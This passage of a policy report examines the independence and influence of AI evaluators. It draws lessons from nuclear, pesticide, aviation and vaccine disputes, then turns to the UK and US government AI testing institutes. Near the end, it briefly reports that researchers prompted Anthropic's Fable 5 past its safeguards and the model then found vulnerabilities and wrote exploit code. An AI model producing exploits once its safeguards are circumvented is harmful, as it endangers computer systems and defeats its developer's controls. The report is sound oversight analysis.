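An average shift of a fifth of a category is modest, but it can matter a great deal for a bond just below an important cut-off. If AI evaluators behave the same way, their findings should be most generous where a developer is an especially valuable client or its model is close to a threshold. An average across all of an evaluator's reports could hide this pattern.

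### Who tests AI, and on what terms

Studies of AI evaluators have mostly recorded who does the testing and what resources they control. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined 12 African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They started with more than 200 possible sources and kept the projects with enough public documentation. For each, they recorded who designed the evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models. Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

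The researchers counted a team as controlling its resources only if no provider could withdraw them at will. A charitable grant met this standard, while free computing credits from a technology company counted as partial control at best. African teams led the design of eight projects but fully controlled the resources for only two, which were also the only projects the researchers rated as highly independent. These were a speech recognition project by Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text.

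Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between resources and independence is partly built into their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also don't claim a statistical result from 12 projects. But the cases show that a lack of hardware isn't always the obstacle to independence. One study of fetal ultrasound used scans from hospitals in five African countries and needed only a single consumer-grade graphics processor. African clinicians and researchers helped collect the images, but their institutions did not design the evaluation or carry out the analysis.

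To see whether wealthier countries have the same problem, the researchers coded the roles of ten government AI institutes in three joint testing exercises. This produced 29 records rather than 30 because the United States missed the last exercise. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Neither Kenya's institute nor Canada's has a documented model run in any of the three, so national income can't fully explain which institutes run models. These two institutes may have agreed to specialise in other work, and the reports may have left out some of what they did.

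In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers created new tests involving fraud, phishing and impersonation. The lead institute ran those tests and scored them with its own tools. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan evaluators were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring method. This division of work could affect the accuracy of a risk estimate even if every institute acted in good faith.

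Research on AI's wider effects on society also has regional gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) mapped evaluations by developers and by third parties. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, it found that the Global South was underrepresented both among the evaluators and among the subjects of evaluation frameworks. A government there may therefore have to rely on estimates from people who have never tested the model in local conditions.

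In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the organisation SaferAI scored 12 AI developers' published safety policies on 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

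Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who would at least be separate from the staff making the decision. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, so an outside evaluator who finds that a model has a dangerous ability can't easily show that releasing the model breaks the company's policy.

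Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score. A company might delay a release because of an evaluator's warning without having promised to, or promise an outside review and ignore the result. Control over resources doesn't guarantee influence, since SAfriSenti's team could be fully independent and still have no effect on any developer. These AI studies measure conditions that might help evaluators gain influence, but not whether evaluators' findings changed anyone's decisions.

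### How to study AI evaluators' influence

A study like those of the FDA would need a list of the findings that evaluators gave to developers and governments, including unpublished ones. Researchers who used only published findings could miss the cases in which a company had the most reason to keep quiet. For each finding, they would need the date, the model version and the evaluator's view of how serious the risk was.

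Researchers would need to record what the developer or government did next, such as releasing the model, delaying it, adding a safeguard or restricting access. They should choose the follow-up period in advance, because in the FDA studies, who appeared stricter depended on when the count ended. A period of several years would be too long for a model that its developer replaces within months.

The study would also need the estimate the developer made before seeing the evaluator's finding, so that researchers could identify disagreements. Suppose an evaluator and a developer assess 100 risks and agree on 90, and the decision follows their shared view each time. If the decision follows the evaluator in two of the ten disputes, decisions match the evaluator's view 92 per cent of the time, even though the evaluator prevailed in only 20 per cent of the disputes.

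To distinguish capture from a sensible discount for bias, researchers should count disputes in which the evaluator saw more danger separately from those in which it saw less. If decision-makers follow 80 per cent of evaluators' warnings and 50 per cent of their reassurances, a study would need about 40 disputes of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. There may be too few disputes over whole models, but researchers could include smaller ones, such as those over whether a particular safeguard works.

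Even a complete list of disputes would miss some of the evaluators' influence, because a developer that expects a strict evaluation may fix its model before a dispute arises. Researchers could look for this influence using the method of the bond study. If AI companies bring outside evaluators in-house at different times, researchers could check whether a company's decisions change when the evaluators arrive, using the other companies as a comparison. They would also have to track what happened after each release, because a developer that overrules an evaluator is sometimes right.

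Access to records is likely to be the main obstacle. Researchers can count the votes of the FDA's advisory committees because the law requires the committees to meet in public, with rare exceptions. AI evaluators often work under confidentiality agreements, and the US government's process for judging models' cyber capabilities is classified. Evaluators could deposit a dated copy of each finding with a regulator or university, which could release it to researchers after the security and commercial risks had passed.

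## Four disputes over risk estimates in other fields

AI evaluators' confidential findings are hard to trace, but some disputes in other fields produced official inquiries, court papers and internal surveys. These records show what happened to experts after someone attacked their risk estimates for nuclear reactors, a weedkiller and an airliner, or their advice on vaccines.

### The odds of a reactor meltdown

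The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Its 1957 study of a worst-case accident predicted alarming consequences but gave no credible probability. The commission didn't publish a 1965 update, which predicted worse consequences because reactors had grown. A contractor put the chance of a catastrophe at between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion a year. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the nuclear regulator, calls that estimate "impossibly optimistic". When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the update in 1970, the commission refused and promised a new study.

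Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the new study, known as WASH-1400. About 60 people worked on it over three years. By the time they finished in 1975, Congress had replaced the commission with a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Rasmussen's team had to estimate the odds of an accident that had never happened at an American commercial plant. They drew event trees, which start with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. They also drew fault trees, which work backwards from a system's failure to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers had some records of how often pumps and valves fail, and the team combined these figures into a probability for the accident.

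The calculation can badly underestimate the risk if failures share a cause. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, the pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a maintenance mistake, the pumps fail together about once in 900 attempts.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and said its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. For 100 reactors, it put the chance of an accident killing at least 1,000 people at one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. The team left it to "a broader segment of society" to judge what risk was acceptable. But the Executive Summary, which most readers relied on, was full of such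 comparisons, and the NRC's press release used them to stress that reactors were very safe.

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall told the NRC that many people thought the report gave a misleading impression of certainty. He wanted an independent group to write a new summary, but the NRC set up a technical review instead. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the review's panel of seven, whose members held a wide range of views on nuclear safety.

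*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) criticised the error range that Rasmussen's team gave for the core-melt probability much more firmly than the probability itself. The review panel could not tell whether the probability was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which pushed the estimate up, and had dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, which pushed it down. But the panel was certain that the error range was too narrow, because the data were thin and the statistics poor, although it couldn't say by how much.

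Reviewers friendlier to the industry agreed that the study's uncertainty range was too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argues that the study's average result was probably 12 times too high, which would make reactors safer than Rasmussen had estimated, but also that its error bars were 13 times too small.

Lewis and colleagues also complained that the report was so hard to follow that outside scientists couldn't review it properly. Even so, they called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more.

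The NRC accepted these findings on 18 January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It still supported wider use of the method. Staff could, for example, use the study's probabilities to compare two designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

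The public largely missed this distinction. The New York Times ran the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". The regulator's staff also became wary of the method, and one official who later ran its reactor division recalled "a chilling effect", according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, an essay by NRC historian Thomas Wellock.

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but the operators, misled by their instruments, did not realise this and shut down pumps that the reactor needed. Rasmussen's team had studied a different plant design and had not described this exact sequence, but they had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers when most safety work concentrated on large pipe breaks. This was one of the study's best findings, but the NRC had publicised the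 study's weakest result instead. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had warned that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect the danger of small leaks and human error.

The accident is weaker evidence about the one-in-20,000 figure. American commercial reactors had run for a total of perhaps 400 years by then. The chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2 per cent if the figure was right, and about 10 per cent at the top of the study's stated range. If a partial melt counts, the accident suggests that the estimate was too low, but a single event can't show by how much.

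Official inquiries into the accident called for more use of risk assessment. In 1990 the NRC published a study of five plants, using 15 more years of data than WASH-1400. Its results were similar, but it found the plants somewhat safer. A 1995 policy statement supported using risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the data allowed. Wellock thinks risk assessment recovered because engineers could use it to make reactors safer once they no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies.

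### Two verdicts on glyphosate

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to people.

A hazard is something that can cause harm at some dose, while risk is the chance of harm at the doses people receive. IARC classifies hazards, so its verdict isn't an estimate of how likely a farmer or consumer is to get cancer. EFSA also estimates risk. A substance can be a hazard and still pose very little risk, so people often say that both bodies were right.

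This explanation is incomplete because EFSA's 2015 conclusion was about hazard too. The European Chemicals Agency, which assesses only hazard, also reached a different conclusion from IARC in 2017 and 2022, as G4Food's *Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei* reports.

They had also read different evidence. IARC used publicly available studies, including some on commercial weedkillers that mix glyphosate with other chemicals. EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself and also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted to win approval. Charles Benbrook, an economist who has testified for people suing Roundup's maker, Monsanto, compared the studies that IARC and the EPA used to decide whether glyphosate damages DNA. He reported in 2019 that the EPA had relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99 per cent of which found no damage, while IARC had relied mostly on published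 studies, 70 per cent of which found damage.

Benbrook's comparison doesn't show which set of studies is right. Companies have an interest in finding no damage, but journals may prefer to publish studies that find some. Because IARC relied on published evidence, it left out new results from a large American study of pesticide users. Those results showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma but did not appear in a journal until 2018.

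Published work wasn't always independent either. A 2000 review by three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people. The EPA and other regulators cited it, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). Court documents released in 2017 revealed that Monsanto employees had written the review without being named as authors, but the journal took eight more years to retract it (Retraction Watch, *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025).

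The journal's editor also objected that the review relied only on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored other long-term research, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. Dozens of toxicologists want the journal to reverse the retraction (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*). The retraction removes a reason to trust the safety finding, but it doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer.

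IARC cannot restrict a chemical, but its finding was expensive for Monsanto. More than 100,000 people with cancer, or their families, sued the company for failing to warn them. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, has spent about $11 billion on settlements, according to the ABA Journal. The High Plains Journal's *High court sides with Monsanto on Roundup cancer warning label* reports that in February 2026 the company proposed a nationwide settlement covering current and future lymphoma claims.

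On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court blocked most of these claims. A Missouri jury had awarded $1.25 million to John Durnell, who blamed his lymphoma on about 20 years of using Roundup. The justices ruled seven to two that state law could not require a cancer warning on Roundup's label because the EPA had approved the label without one (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The dissenting justices argued that federal law also bans misleading labels, even ones the agency has approved, and that Missouri law required nothing more.

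The Supreme Court decided whose estimate of glyphosate's cancer risk counts, and didn't have to decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. Coastal Review's *Supreme Court sides with herbicide maker in lymphoma case* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that people who think the EPA has missed something can petition the agency.

But the EPA is redoing this estimate. In 2022 another court threw out the human health part of its previous assessment, and the agency expects to finish a new one in early 2027, according to GeekWeek's *Niepokojące ustalenia w sprawie glifosatu. Znaleźli związek z rakiem krwi*. *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* (Gillam, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the EPA agreed to work with the health department on a wider review. The two agencies are under different pressures. President Trump declared glyphosate production important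 to national security in February, while the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long argued that the chemical is dangerous.

In November, researchers at the National Institutes of Health, part of Kennedy's department, released three analyses linking glyphosate to cancer. The analyses reviewed older studies and had not yet been peer-reviewed. The evidence was stronger in rodents than in people, where it was inconsistent. Health Nerd, a pseudonymous critic, argues in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026) that the analyses contain no new data and give little support to a link.

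The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, counters in *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) that the EPA's own cancer findings never get peer review. This claim is overstated, because the EPA took its glyphosate evidence to an independent scientific panel in 2016, as National Law Review's *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment* (2026) notes.

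The European dispute also continues. In 2025 an international team led by Italy's Ramazzini Institute linked glyphosate to more tumours in an experiment on 1,020 rats, some of which received only the daily dose the European Union considers acceptable for people. A German government institute objected that some of the tumours were not more common at higher doses. In 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's experts decided that the study did not justify reclassifying glyphosate, and EFSA was given six months to report on the risk.

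### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. At Boeing, these employees acted for the FAA while the company paid and managed them. They helped certify the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017.

The disputed risk estimate concerned MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing judged that an accidental activation would not be catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. FAA rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a worse rating would have made it very hard to justify a system that relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, but many of the FAA officials responsible for the plane didn't know.

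In October 2018 a false sensor reading activated the MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed. The FAA then estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, bringing total deaths to 346. China and the European Union grounded the model before the FAA did.

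An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and had not properly understood it. In September 2020 the House transportation committee published a harsher account. It found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

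In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements for the 737 MAX, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots.

Congress reformed the system in December 2020 but still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must approve each employee who acts for it and assign them advisers from its own staff, and a manager who interferes with their work can be fined. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to retaliate against these employees.

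The same weakness could affect evaluators embedded in AI companies. Boeing's representatives had all the access an employee has, but that access did not ensure that the FAA learned what Boeing knew.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. The CDC does not have to follow this advice, but in the past it usually did. The committee's votes also help determine which vaccines insurers must cover and which the government buys for poorer children.

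On 9 June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members. He accused the committee of conflicts of interest and said a "clean sweep" was needed to restore public trust. The accusation was a weak argument for removing everyone. In August, Genevieve Kanter and her colleagues reported that the share of members with declared conflicts had fallen from 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024.

Kennedy chose replacements within days, including several critics of vaccines or of the government's pandemic policies. The new committee stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccines for everyone and left the choice to individuals. In December 2025 it dropped the advice that all babies get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth, and advised instead that parents decide with a doctor if the mother had tested negative.

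The CDC's director, Susan Monarez, lost her job in August 2025 after less than a month. She told senators that Kennedy had demanded she approve the committee's recommendations before seeing them, but he denied it. The CDC recommended vaccinating every child against 17 diseases until January 2026, when it cut the number to 11 without a vote by the new committee.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, temporarily blocked the January changes, along with the appointments of most of the new members and the votes they had taken. He based his ruling on how the government had made its decisions, so, like the Supreme Court in the glyphosate case, he did not have to resolve the scientific dispute.

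Many doctors and states had already turned to other advisers. The Academy published its own vaccine schedule, and California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations. A group of north-eastern states did much the same. The main association of health insurers promised coverage until the end of 2026 for every vaccine the old committee had recommended. So the old advice kept much of its influence after the committee's members had lost their posts, but parents in different states could now get different official recommendations.

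### How each body lost its authority

| Dispute | How experts lost authority | What happened to their influence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | They claimed more precision than their data allowed | Their method returned, with limits on its use |
| Glyphosate | Rival bodies asked partly different questions and used different evidence | Each body kept part of its audience |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Inspectors depended on the company they inspected | Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control |
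| Vaccine advice | A politician dismissed them | Doctors and states turned to other advisers |

Claiming too much precision was the easiest problem to fix. The NRC could drop the summary and keep the method, because fault trees were still useful for finding weak points even when nobody trusted the overall probability. An AI evaluator that publishes its tests separately from its conclusion about overall risk could likewise withdraw the conclusion and keep the tests.

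Experts can clear up some apparent contradictions by explaining whether they are assessing hazard or risk. In AI, this is roughly the difference between what a model can do in a test and how likely it is to cause harm once released. But experts asking the same question can still disagree about which studies to trust, as the chemicals agency and IARC did.

Boeing withheld information that the FAA needed, so more careful wording would not have helped there. It would not have protected the vaccine advisers either, because the health secretary could dismiss them however good their work was. An evaluator that wants to survive a hostile government needs fixed terms, its own funding or an audience outside that government. The vaccine advisers' recommendations survived partly because doctors already trusted them.

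An agency can also keep its formal authority after others stop trusting its judgment. The EPA's approval of Roundup's label now blocks most lawsuits even though a court has rejected part of the assessment behind it. The FAA still certifies Boeing's planes, but foreign regulators checked the 737 MAX for themselves before letting it fly again.

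## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each set up a government institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models. Neither can force a company to hand over a model or stop a company from releasing one, so both have far less formal authority than the FAA had over Boeing. By the end of 2026, the British institute was sending its findings to the Prime Minister, while the American one had stopped publishing and had no permanent director.

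| | UK AISI | CAISI, later CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | November 2023, under Rishi Sunak's government | 2023, under an executive order by President Biden |
| Place in government | Directorate of the science department | Part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department |
| Reported yearly budget | About £66 million | $10 million |
| Director in late 2026 | Henry de Zoete | Acting director only |
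| Power to demand a model | None | None of its own |
| Reports on models | Still publishing in December 2026 | Halted in June 2026 |
| Clearest effect on a decision | National advice on cyber defence | Review of Fable 5's safeguards before export controls ended |

### How Britain's institute gained its standing

Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in the same month that it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. A later government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can widen or narrow its work without new legislation.

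The money has helped the institute recruit technical experts, although it pays less than AI companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. The institute also built Inspect, an open-source program for running tests that several other national institutes and private evaluators now use. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Nobody had to adopt the institute's tools or copy its design, so their spread is good evidence of its epistemic authority.

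Companies let UK AISI test their models under voluntary agreements. In return, they get expert scrutiny and can tell customers and officials that a government has examined the model. For example, in defending Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) listed UK AISI among the bodies that had together spent thousands of hours trying to break them.

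### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without giving UK AISI access. The company's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to Parliament. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model.

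On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

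A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared a new model with partners. This is a reasonable aim for a model that can find flaws in government computers. The official also said the White House had followed this policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is harder to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch and of GPT-6 Astra before its September release. American agencies may have seen both models before UK AISI did, in which case only the delay for Britain was new.

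The White House had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the Politico report.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This was weak evidence in the dispute, because the White House's reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Narayan did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1, and ministers never confirmed that it had lost access to any other model.

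On 1 December, UK AISI published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said the institute had examined a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. This was better evidence that at least one of the two companies was sharing unreleased models again.

### What is left when access goes

Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If UK AISI lost access to unreleased models, it would keep its staff, software and reputation. It could still buy access to publicly sold models and download open-weight models, whose files the developers publish, but it would learn about new dangers later. The institute has found that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If it could test only open-weight models,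 a dangerous ability might be in public use for half a year before the institute measured it.

A finding made after a product's launch is also easier to ignore, because acting on it may mean taking something away from paying customers, and officials must also weigh that disruption. Before launch, a company can add a safeguard without disappointing anyone outside the company.

Parliament could require companies to provide access, as the EU has done. Such a law would help if a company sold a model in Britain but refused to let the institute examine it. It would probably have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers. If the law conflicted with an instruction from Washington, an American company would also have strong reasons to obey Washington.

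Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help set requirements for British evaluation firms and research ways to verify AI agreements and trace what AI agents do. No foreign official could stop that work. It would not replace early testing, though, because even evaluation firms held to a good standard can't warn ministers about a model that nobody in Britain has seen.

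The institute's dependence on companies might also make it reluctant to publish bad news about them. In December it did report that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But a company can accept a report that its model is extremely capable, since that also advertises the model. Publishing a report that a company's safeguards were poor, against the company's wishes, would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

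### From a test result to national advice

TRT Haber reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham received the December findings before a speech on 30 November, in which he called for a clear limit to keep people in control of AI. He said the world had reached a "tipping point" and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). An AI-assisted attack a week earlier had also given him reason for concern, disabling many of the online services that millions of benefit claimants use.

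The test is much more clearly linked to the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, which published new guidance alongside the results. The centre warned organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. It also told them to take systems offline if they don't need the internet, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

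The centre's staff had helped to review the simulated network's defences, so they understood the test they were relying on. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. American nuclear officials had dropped this kind of warning when they publicised the 1975 reactor study. Haigh also conceded that none of his advice was new, but the test had changed how urgently he thought organisations should follow it.

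None of this delayed GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released two weeks before UK AISI published its finding. OpenAI said the released version had stricter safeguards than the one tested, and the institute may have influenced those safeguards privately. The published finding changed the government's advice to possible victims, but the decision about release remained with OpenAI.

### America's centre loses its directors

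President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI established the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also retitled its general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*.

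After the first renaming, the centre kept testing models and published critical evaluations of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development. In May 2026 it expanded its testing agreements with AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

It did this with about an eighth of the British institute's budget and frequent changes of director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director in April 2026, and officials reportedly pushed him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. Since then NIST's head has also served as the centre's acting director.

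Other parts of government have meanwhile taken over some of CAISI's work. The June executive order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for assessing models' cyber abilities. The White House then created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate security reviews and manage access to certain advanced models. The White House did not list CAISI among the participants.

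In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement leaves no transfer order for Congress to examine, and outsiders can't easily tell whose instructions the staff are following.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, an unusual request for a company to make about its own examiner. It may simply want better tests, but it may also prefer to deal with a technical agency that negotiates with companies rather than an intelligence agency that works in secret.

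In early December, government officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are keeping the accord, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that studies technology and civil rights, had already asked what government testers are for if companies set up their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators.

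### The argument over secrecy

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see. The pause was supposed to be temporary, but CAISI still wasn't publishing reports five months later.

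There are serious security reasons to keep some results secret. A hostile government could use a detailed report to identify the model most worth stealing, and a criminal could learn from it how testers got around a safeguard. Published test questions can also end up in a later model's training data and make its score meaningless. Companies may hand over more sensitive material if they trust the government not to release it.

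Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted much of this in a letter of 26 June to two White House officials, which the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published. He praised the NSA's expertise and warned that foreign adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with models. But he asked the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's published reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models by describing security flaws, and that other researchers could build on its published findings.

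Secrecy also makes political interference harder to detect. If an official softened a finding to help a favoured company, or exaggerated one to hurt a disfavoured one, a classified process would hide it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and the administration's openness to outside interests had already undermined trust in its oversight of AI. Secrecy would hurt even an honest centre, because scientists and legislators could not judge it by its work. Carpenter's history of the FDA suggests that such an agency will struggle to win allies when someone more powerful wants to overrule it.

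The security case for secrecy is strongest for unfixed flaws and the tests themselves, and much weaker for the model's version, the general conclusion and how confident the testers were. UK AISI published the last three in December, in cooperation with part of Britain's signals intelligence agency.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, three days after CAISI's halt became public, the US government made the most drastic decision any government had yet made about a released AI model. The episode is a good test of whose risk estimate counted.

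Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few partners who defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

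On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence for every transfer of either model to any "'foreign person' wherever located". This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

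Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the use of one against an AI model as unprecedented. Export control experts questioned whether this use was lawful, because customers use these models remotely and the export rules don't cover remote access.

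Using an is-informed letter also limited who could question the evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order, S&P Global (2026) reported. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their approval.

#### Who found the problem

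According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technical finding came from researchers at Amazon, who found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and is a partner in Anthropic's cyber defence programme.

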